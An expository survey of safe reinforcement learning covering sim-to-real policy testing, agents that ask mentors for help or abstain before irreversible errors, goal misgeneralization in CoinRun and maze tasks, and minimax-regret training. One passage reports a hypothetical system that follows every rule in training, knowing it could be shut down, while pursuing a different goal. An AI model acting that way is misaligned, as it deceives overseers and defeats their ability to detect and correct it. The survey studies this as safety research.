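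*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses whether to replace one policy with another. Its method, Dejavu, requires a policy that already works safely in the real environment. A new policy trains in the simulator, and the tester estimates the new policy's cost from recorded trips of the old one. Because the test uses only real trips, even a badly wrong simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a poor simulator produces policies that need more data to pass or that never pass.

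The estimate gives more weight to trips that the new policy would be more likely to make. Suppose the old policy turns right in 10% of trips and the new one would do so in 90%. Each right-hand trip gets a weight of 90%/10%, or 9. If 1,000 recorded trips include 100 right turns and the only fall happens on one of those 100 trips, the estimated fall rate is 9 × 1/1,000, or 0.9%. For longer trips, the method multiplies the ratios for all the choices made so far. This product is the same ratio that grows to α^T in *SPoRt*, but here the tester calculates it for each recorded trip instead of assuming the worst case.

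To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the tester calculates an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost. The calculation resembles a series of bets against the claim that the expected cost is at least m. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can reject the claim if the gambler gets there. The method remains valid however often the tester checks the results, so the tester can approve the policy as soon as the limit is low enough.

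Each test adds another chance of a wrong approval, and the number of tests is unlimited here. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed lifetime risk into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. They also pass a successful test's share on to later tests. With a lifetime risk of 5%, their rule gives the first test a risk of 1.25%.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the largest permitted weight. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.05, γ is 0.99, each recorded trip has 1,000 steps and no weight exceeds 10. Under the paper's general formula, which allows a cost of 1 at every step, the first test needs at least 96,000 trips without any cost. If a fall can happen only once per trip, the range of possible results is much smaller, so about 900 trips would be enough.

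Sparse rewards raise these numbers. As in *SPoRt*, increasing the success rate from one in 1,000 episodes to one in two requires a ratio of at least 500, so some weights must be at least that large. Even with at most one fall per trip, the test then needs about 44,000 trips without a fall. If the old policy never takes an action that the new one depends on, the recorded trips don't show how dangerous that action is. The average weight would then be below 1, which the tester can use as a warning. A tester who ignores this warning, or who cuts off weights above the permitted maximum, may underestimate the risk of a fall.

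The proof also requires that the new policy wasn't trained on the current policy's recorded trips, since it could otherwise fit the accidents in them by luck. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators and report that the results support their theory. Their limit, like SOOPER's budget, applies to discounted cost, so later accidents count for less.

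### If the building changes during learning

SafeMDP, SOOPER and recovery-based shielding all assume that the environment is smooth in a known sense and stays the same while the agent learns. They also need a starting set of states or a starting policy that is safe in the real world. Dejavu doesn't need smoothness, but its recorded trips must come from the same environment as future ones. None of these guarantees covers a change to the environment partway through, such as someone waxing the floor.

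SOOPER's theory is especially sensitive to such a change. It keeps only the models of the dynamics that fit the data from every episode so far. After 1,000 episodes on a dry floor, this set may exclude the dynamics of a waxed floor, and new data can't restore them because the set never grows. The designer would have to discard the old data and return to the prior policy, which must also be safe on the waxed floor.

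Like the shields, SOOPER can't protect the robot from cardboard if the robot's state doesn't include it. Earlier trips across solid floor lower the model's uncertainty, so the penalty is small and the move passes the handover test. If the state includes a camera image, the cardboard may look unfamiliar enough to trigger a handover. But it may also look like brown carpet that the robot has crossed safely, and the smoothness assumption would then lead the model to predict that the cardboard is safe too.

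Even handing control to the prior policy in time helps only if that policy avoids the cardboard. A controller that has kept a robot safe in a thousand buildings may still drive it across the cardboard. A robot without a reliable safe policy may need a person to tell it when to stop.

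## Asking for help or abstaining when errors cannot be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which a robot with no map, no safe policy and no earlier data faces two unmarked doors. One door leads to a room where the robot earns 1 point per step forever, and the other to a room where it earns nothing. Neither room has a way out.

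No learning algorithm can guarantee that the robot chooses the door to Heaven. The robot observes the same things before its choice whether Heaven is on the left or the right, so the algorithm chooses the left door with the same probability q in both cases. It succeeds with probability q if Heaven is on the left and 1 − q if Heaven is on the right, and one of these is at most 50%. By the time the robot knows which door was correct, it can't go back. Choosing the wrong door is an irreversible error, meaning that no later behaviour can make up for it.

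### Ways around the problem

Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, most commonly that the agent can recover from every error, either because someone resets it after each episode or because it can get from any state to any other. Some theories achieve the same effect by defining regret relative to the best behaviour from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent stuck where all actions are equally bad then has no regret. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

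In some settings, it is reasonable to assume that an agent can recover from its errors. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gives an agent an explicit operation that takes back its last move. In two benchmark environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99%, and reward was 55–66% higher than with ordinary Q-learning. The paper leaves a real-world equivalent to future research.

When an agent gets stuck, a person can sometimes reset it. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their agent learns to recognise states it can't leave without help and asks a person to reset the scene. The person also labels some past states as reversible or not. Every state before a reversible one is also reversible, so a binary search can find the point of no return in a sequence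 of 10,000 steps with about 14 labels. In difficult tasks, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But it still enters irreversible states while learning, which is acceptable if it only drops an object but not if the robot could fall and break.

Another option is prior knowledge, such as a list of dangerous actions or a safe starting policy. The last option is help from a mentor, who can show the agent what to do before it acts.

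### Mentors and lists of possible worlds

Kosoy's agent has an advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and works out the best policy under that hypothesis.

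Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current situation under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act. The agent needs to know only that the advisor might take an action, so it can eventually do much better than an advisor who takes the best action one time in ten.

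If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its average regret shrinks as 1/H^(1/4) and the number of requests for help grows as H^(1/4). For H = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the average regret is 0.03 and the agent makes only about 32 requests. But with ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the omitted factors multiply the regret bound by at least 75, even if the formula's one unspecified constant is 1. The bound is then above 2, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be true, so it doesn't apply if the environment contains a pit covered with cardboard and none of the hypotheses includes one.

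Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a much longer list. It can be infinite and include every environment that a computer program could simulate, so the designer doesn't have to think of the cardboard. Their agent selects the most probable models on the list until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then follows the policy that does best in its worst case across the selected models.

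Suppose β is 95% and four models have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The robot considers only the first three. If the cardboard covers a pit in the third model, the robot plans for that possibility, but it ignores the danger if the pit appears only in the fourth.

The agent asks its mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before. For example, if the robot has never fallen into a pit, the agent is very unlikely to cause the first fall, though the mentor might. The designer doesn't have to define a fall for the agent, but the event must belong to a class whose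 complexity the designer has limited in advance. Once the mentor has caused one fall, the guarantee no longer applies to later falls.

The proof assumes that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum, so it doesn't cover tasks where most steps give zero reward. A designer could meet this condition by giving 0.1 for an ordinary step and 1 for reaching the door. The larger obstacle is that the calculation is intractable for such a general list, so the result describes an ideal agent.

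*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues this line of work. Its agent hands control to a mentor when the value it expects falls to a fixed low level. It also follows a randomly chosen mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it might otherwise miss. The agent is meant to perform well without doing anything that all its mentors would avoid.

### Learning from similar situations

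An agent can also judge whether a situation is similar to one where the mentor has already helped. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call their version of this idea local generalization. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, they assume that

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

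- π(s) is the mentor's action in the current situation.
- π(s′) is the mentor's action in an earlier situation s′.
- L limits how quickly old advice becomes unreliable.

If L is 0.1 per metre and the mentor demonstrated an action 20 centimetres away, copying it changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. The distance doesn't have to be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

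Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the agent's total added chance of catastrophe to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. It isn't enough for the average per step to approach zero, because small risks at each step can add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

Local generalization alone doesn't make this possible. The mentor's rule must also come from a known class simple enough to learn. They prove that if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. A simple rule without local generalization isn't enough either.

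The 2025 theorem extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent may face infinitely many states, nobody resets it, and it knows nothing about the environment at the start. Regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state and then act independently. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. Under the theorem, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than T.

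### How the proof works

The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. Suppose the robot takes a million steps, two numbers describe each state, and L is 1. Suppose also that the mentor's rule is simple enough that a learner who saw the mentor's answer after every step would make at most one mistake.

1. The first reduction replaces constant feedback with occasional answers. The robot asks at random on one step in ten and learns only from those steps. It makes at most one mistake on them, so it can expect at most about ten mistakes overall.
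2. The second reduction makes the mistakes less dangerous. Before following the learner's choice, the robot looks for an earlier state within a distance of 0.01 where the mentor took the same action. If there isn't one, it asks. Each of the ten mistakes therefore adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe, or 0.1 in total.
3. The third reduction goes from safety to reward. It treats any difference in where the agent's and the mentor's actions lead as a possible catastrophe. If these differences add up to at most 0.1, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is always within 0.1 of the mentor's. It then loses at most about 0.1 points per step on average.

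In this example, the robot asks the mentor about 100,000 random questions. It also asks when a state is unfamiliar, which adds roughly 20,000 questions, because the robot has two actions and a small two-dimensional space can hold only about 10,000 points that are more than 0.01 apart. If each answer takes ten seconds, the mentor spends more than 300 hours answering.

The third step has two versions. One requires the reward to change gradually between similar states, which rules out a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at a door. The final theorem uses the other version, so its proof still holds when rewards are sparse. That version can drop the requirement because the first reduction already limits the number of mistakes.

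### The price of many dimensions

If n numbers describe each state, regret and the number of requests for help over T steps both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives the average regret per step and, approximately, the share of steps on which the robot asks for help.

| Numbers describing each state | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1 |
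|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^22 |

At one step per second, 10^22 steps would take over 20,000 times the age of the universe. The number is so large because the algorithm needs enough demonstrations to have one near every possible state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably.

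The theorem allows for distribution shift in two ways. For some very simple classes of mentor rules, the states can arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses. Many ordinary rules don't qualify, such as "turn back if the slope exceeds some limit" when the robot doesn't know the limit. An adversary can always present a slope in the middle of the range still in doubt, so the robot can be wrong every time. For such rules, the theorem requires the distribution of states at each step to have density at most 1/σ relative to some fixed distribution. The theorem's bounds get worse as σ gets smaller.

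### Copying a mentor instead of searching for the reward

The agent in this theorem never observes rewards. It learns from the mentor's actions, so it doesn't have to find a rare reward by chance. In the chain of 20 junctions, a mentor who knows the way can show the robot the correct turn at each one, so the robot needs 20 demonstrations instead of a long random search.

The guarantee then depends on the mentor for reward as well as safety. If the mentor never finds the door, a robot with zero regret doesn't have to find it either. Kosoy's agent could do better than its advisor, but only because the advisor sometimes takes the best action and the agent already knows the reward function.

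As with SOOPER, a robot that earned nothing could satisfy the regret bound for a long time. Suppose the mentor makes a delivery every 200 steps and earns 1 point for each, or 0.005 points per step. If states are two-dimensional and we ignore constants, the bound drops to 0.005 only after 64 trillion steps. The limit on added catastrophe risk is more informative here because it doesn't depend on how often rewards arrive.

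### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, the agent observes an input and either runs that policy (commits) or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns the result only if it commits.

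An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a fully familiar input, called the origin. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

The first theorem shows why the agent has to be cautious. Suppose inputs lie at distance 1 with probability 1/2, distance 2 with probability 1/4, distance 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing earns 1 − L × distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms make this mistake because they begin by trying every action once.

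The second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input lies at distance 1,000. Committing always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in the other. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it commits, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both. Its expected regret is at least 1,000 × (1 − q) in the first world and 999 × q in the second. Whatever q is, one of these is at least about 500. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret.

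Their algorithm therefore learns only where its mistakes can't be too costly. It follows these rules:

1. Draw a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and divide it into small bins.
2. Abstain whenever an input falls outside this region.
3. Inside the region, commit unless earlier results from the same bin already show that committing is harmful there.

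For a million rounds, the radius is about 14. If L is 1, a single mistake inside the region loses at most about 14 points, which the agent can make up over the remaining rounds. The algorithm still does some harm, because it has to commit in a bad bin several times before it learns to abstain there.

Liaw and Plaut prove that average regret approaches zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which can include very unfamiliar inputs. If the share of inputs beyond distance r is about 1/r, the robot abstains on roughly 7% of a million rounds because the input falls outside the region. The bound on average regret is also loose. With two-dimensional inputs, the algorithm divides the region into about 600,000 bins for a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound drops below 1 only after about 10^20 rounds.

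With a sparse reward, falling and abstaining score the same, so the algorithm never learns to abstain unless the designer gives falls a negative reward. The algorithm's proof, like SOOPER's, assumes that rewards change gradually, so it does not cover a pit hidden under cardboard.

The paper acknowledges that no error in its model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes small if the agent has enough rounds left. The model doesn't represent cases like a robot that is destroyed in its first fall and has no rounds left.

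### Actions the agent doesn't know it has

An agent may also miss the reward because it doesn't know that a useful action exists. The robot might be able to open the door by pressing a panel that nobody included in its list of actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Whether an agent can learn to behave almost optimally depends on how the chance of a discovery changes after repeated failures.

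Suppose one action remains undiscovered, and the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)². The probability of still not having found it after t attempts is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

The chance that the agent has missed the action is 75% after one attempt, about 55% after ten and 50.5% after 100, and it stays above 50% however long the agent explores. If that action is the only way to the reward, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal result.

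If an agent's chance of making a discovery on attempt t is 1/(t + 1), the probability that it has found nothing after t attempts is also 1/(t + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. Halpern and colleagues prove that near-optimal learning is generally impossible if the discovery chances over all attempts have a finite sum and no single attempt is certain to succeed. If the sum is infinite, as in this example, their algorithm URMAX can learn to behave near-optimally, even without knowing how many states or actions there are.

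A sum that grows without limit can still grow too slowly to be useful. If it grows like ln(ln t) after t attempts, reducing the chance of missing the action to 1% takes about e^100 attempts, a 44-digit number.

The theory behind URMAX assumes that the agent can safely look for new actions and try the ones it finds. URMAX treats an action in a given state as known only after many trials. With 50 states, a planning time of 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formula requires about 8 trillion trials. A robot cannot complete these trials if the new action drives it into a pit. A mentor could show the robot a useful action instead, but Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent already knows every action it can take.

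### Can the mentor be trusted?

The mentor guarantees limit how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so they don't protect against the mentor's own errors. If the mentor would drive across the cardboard, the robot's regret for doing the same is zero.

Advice that sounds sensible can still impair an agent's learning. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned a simple version of the video game Kangaroo almost perfectly by itself, but learned much less well when given the rule that it should go up whenever it was on a ladder. Asking an expert about specific problem areas worked better, producing higher rewards and more stable learning than no advice in a block-stacking task. These results support asking about particular situations instead of relying on general rules, but they concern performance, not irreversible harm.

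The mentor's task also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when the agent proposes it, even if the supervisor would never take those actions. Acting safely is often easier than judging someone else's plan. Both their agent and the one by Plaut and colleagues ask the mentor to act, which avoids part of this problem. The mentor must still be available whenever a robot asks, which Liaw and Plaut note may be impractical when there are very many robots.

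### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The agent in the 2025 theorem must know exactly how far its current state is from the nearest one where the mentor took the action it is considering, though it doesn't need to know L or build its own map of similar situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

Comparing camera images pixel by pixel works poorly because a harmless shadow changes thousands of pixels, while a thin cable that can stop the robot changes very few. A 100-by-100-pixel image also has 10,000 dimensions, which would make the regret bound useless. Engineers can use a neural network to compress images to a few numbers, but those numbers may not distinguish cardboard from brown carpet, in which case local generalization would require an enormous L.

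Text instructions can also differ by one word but require different actions, as with "lock the door before the delivery" and "lock the door after the delivery." A useful measure of similarity has to reflect an action's consequences, which the agent doesn't yet know in an unfamiliar situation.

### Is doing nothing safe?

Liaw and Plaut assume in their model that abstaining is always safe. In practice, whether abstaining is safe depends on where the agent is, as with stopping at a detector's alarm. For example, a robot that stops in front of a fire exit may cause harm.

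The mentor models also assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act, but in practice help can come too late. To allow time for an answer, the designer can slow the robot down or improve its camera, and choose places where it can wait safely. Those choices depend on knowledge of the building, although the theorem doesn't require the agent to have any at the start.

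## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

A robot can avoid every pit and still go to the wrong door if the goal it learned matched the reward only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022). Their best-known example uses the platform game CoinRun.

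### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 steps.

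Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Every level had a coin worth 10 points next to the wall at the right-hand end. In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the collection rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that switched randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

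Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and that more random placement helped further. But so little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

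The CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were a poor guide to its goal. They were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A designer who relied on the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment as well as goal-directed behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be able to do the intended task there, perhaps after a little extra training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition doesn't specify what counts as "low reward", so a designer who wants a guarantee still has to choose a threshold.

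### Why one reward fits many goals

The table compares two policies in five imaginary CoinRun levels.

| Level | Position of the coin | Return from seeking the coin | Return from running right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Right end, after a ditch | 10 | 10 |
| Training 2 | Right end, after two enemies | 10 | 10 |
| Training 3 | Right end, after a staircase | 10 | 10 |
| New 4 | On the ground, halfway | 10 | 10 |
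| New 5 | On a high platform, halfway | 10 | 0 |

Both policies earn 30 points in training, so the learning algorithm can't use the reward to choose between them. A million more levels with the coin at the end wouldn't change this. Level 4 doesn't help either, because the runner picks up the coin in passing, so only level 5 distinguishes the two policies.

The number of goals that match the reward grows quickly with the number of features that never change in training. If ten features of the robot's door stay constant, the robot could learn to seek any of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations of them.

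A denser reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the agent earned a point for every metre it moved closer to the coin, running right would still work as well as seeking the coin in the training levels. But sparse rewards do make an agent more likely to learn a wrong goal when that goal provides more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

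An agent's own success can also put it in a situation where the goal it learned differs from the intended one. In a grid world designed by Shah and colleagues, agents earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

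*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the argument. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective. The result doesn't include an estimate of how likely this is.

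The likelihood that an agent learns the wrong goal depends on which features its network learns most easily, and experiments have given conflicting results about which those are. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained each of 108 agents to reach one object, or two different objects in succession, and then observed its choices between pairs of objects in new mazes. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and when agents were trained on two objects, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

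The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Brown and Young then developed a method that predicts such preferences from the training history with good accuracy. This could help a designer decide which wrong goals to test for, but it doesn't limit how much harm a wrong prediction could cause.

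### Why safety rules do not settle it

Suppose the robot has learned to go to green doors, and it now works in a hospital where the delivery door is blue and the storeroom door is green. A shield keeps it out of pits and away from people. The robot follows all its safety rules but takes every parcel of medicine to the storeroom, so patients don't receive it.

A safety rule only excludes policies that break it. If a robot can seek either the right door or green doors without falling, a rule against falls allows both policies. The rule still limits the damage, since even a robot with the wrong goal will stay out of the pits. The designer could add a rule about the storeroom, but would first have to think of that mistake.

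Greater competence can make the outcome worse when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that chose a bad order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan ahead, which can use a better model of the environment to plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

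Shah and colleagues also consider a hypothetical system that knows its operators may shut it down if it behaves badly. It could follow every rule in training while pursuing a different goal, so it would behave there exactly as the intended system would.

One possible remedy is to keep several policies that all fit the training data and ask a person when the policies disagree. The coin-seeker and the runner would disagree in level 5, for example. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make the agent too cautious. Another approach is to let the agent learn from the changed levels without any reward. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained this way learned to seek the coin.

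### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose that an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary in a robust MDP changes the transition probabilities, but this one chooses whole levels, including the position of the goal. It looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. The regret of policy π in level θ is

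G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true reward. Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of G(π; θ)

In the table, the runner has a regret of 10 in level 5 and 0 in every other level. The adversary therefore keeps choosing level 5, and the runner can improve only by learning to get the coin.

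Choosing the levels with the lowest return wouldn't work as well. If walls enclose the coin in one level, every policy earns zero. An adversary that minimises return can always choose that level, which teaches the agent nothing. Regret in that level is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained against an adversary that minimises return didn't learn to perform well in any level.

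### What the theorems say

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than a chosen amount C of the true return. In non-distinguishing levels, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Because real training is never perfect, they assume only that the trained policy's average return is within ε of the best possible.

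Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.02, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. This is below ε, so ordinary training may accept the policy. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the policy's average loss there is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

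The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the levels. The agent observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. With ε = 0.02, the policy's regret is at most 0.02 in each level, so its average regret is also at most 0.02, however common the distinguishing levels become.

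This requires no density-ratio bound, unlike a guarantee based on average return. In the example, distinguishing levels are 90 times as common in use as in training, which turns an average loss of 0.02 into a useless limit of 1.8. The regret theorem has other conditions:

- Every level in use belongs to the set from which the adversary can choose.
- The agent observes everything relevant about the level.
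- The reward is correct even in rare distinguishing levels.
- Training comes within ε of the optimum against a perfect adversary. If the adversary misses the highest regret by up to η, the guaranteed limit rises to ε + η.

The remedy doesn't require the designer to know the wrong goal or which levels distinguish it from the intended one. But it depends on the assumption about distribution shift that such levels are available for training.

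### Comparison with random sampling

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze tasks. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first task and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. They compared random sampling of levels with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall.

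| Task | Share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needed | Result of choosing levels by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than random sampling |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but editing with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

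The best version, which edited levels and calculated regret exactly, worked well in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Replay helps because an adversary can store these scarce levels and return to them many times. In the two cheese tasks, random sampling used roughly 1.6 million levels during training. If 0.01% of those were distinguishing, the agent would see only about 160 such levels and practise on each one only briefly.

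### Where the method still failed

Each adversary became less effective as distinguishing levels became rarer, and most versions eventually produced agents with the wrong goal. When tested with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, even some of the better agents failed in a few.

Regret is especially difficult to estimate when rewards are sparse. The practical estimate in these experiments was the highest return the agent had achieved in a level minus its current average there. If the agent has never reached the cheese, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero even if the best possible return is 0.95. The adversary may then discard the level the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues blame poor estimates for the failure in the keys-and-chests task, where the agent was unlikely to achieve high returns in distinguishing levels by chance.

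Researchers in 2026 are still working on how to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for better estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy, so it instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This may teach skills efficiently, but it could miss levels where an agent with the wrong goal always fails.

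### Regret when the agent cannot see the danger

Minimax regret can also lead to a dangerous action when two levels look the same. Suppose a sheet of cardboard covers concrete in one building and a pit in another. Driving across earns 1 over concrete and 0 over the pit, while a detour earns 0.8 in both buildings. If the robot drives across with probability q, its regret is 0.2 × (1 − q) in the first building and 0.8 × q in the second. The maximum regret is lowest at q = 0.2, where both regrets equal 0.16. Under the minimax policy, the robot therefore falls into the pit in 20% of episodes in the second building.

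The only penalty for a fall here is the lost reward. If the designer also subtracts 10 points for a fall, the best q drops to about 0.018, so the robot still falls in nearly 2% of episodes. The designer would need a separate limit on falls to rule this out.

Hidden differences also weaken the guarantee elsewhere. No policy can bring the worst-case regret below 0.16 in this example, so training creates no pressure to reduce a regret of 0.16 in an ordinary building. The guaranteed limit on regret there rises from ε to ε + 0.16. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective could fix this by still reducing regret on other levels once the worst case can't improve.

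An adversary also can't choose a level that its software can't produce. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an editing adversary that could move the cheese freely prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training mix had no distinguishing levels. This worked because they had programmed an edit that moved the cheese. If every door in a simulator is green and no edit can repaint one, the robot may still learn to seek green doors, and its regret will be zero in every level the adversary can build.

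## Language-model agents trained on pass-or-fail rewards

A language-model agent consists of a large language model and tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. It reads a task, writes a command, reads the result and continues until it reports that it has finished. In a Markov decision process for this work, the state would include the condition of every computer the agent can reach, and the agent never observes most of that state. If those computers are connected to the internet, nobody can list every possible state in the way a maze's designers can list every place where the cheese might go.

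Developers train many language-model agents by reinforcement learning with a reward that comes only at the end of the task. For example, an agent may write 200 commands to repair a program, then receive 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) lists such "verifiable rewards" among the techniques that have made reinforcement learning central to the later training of language models.

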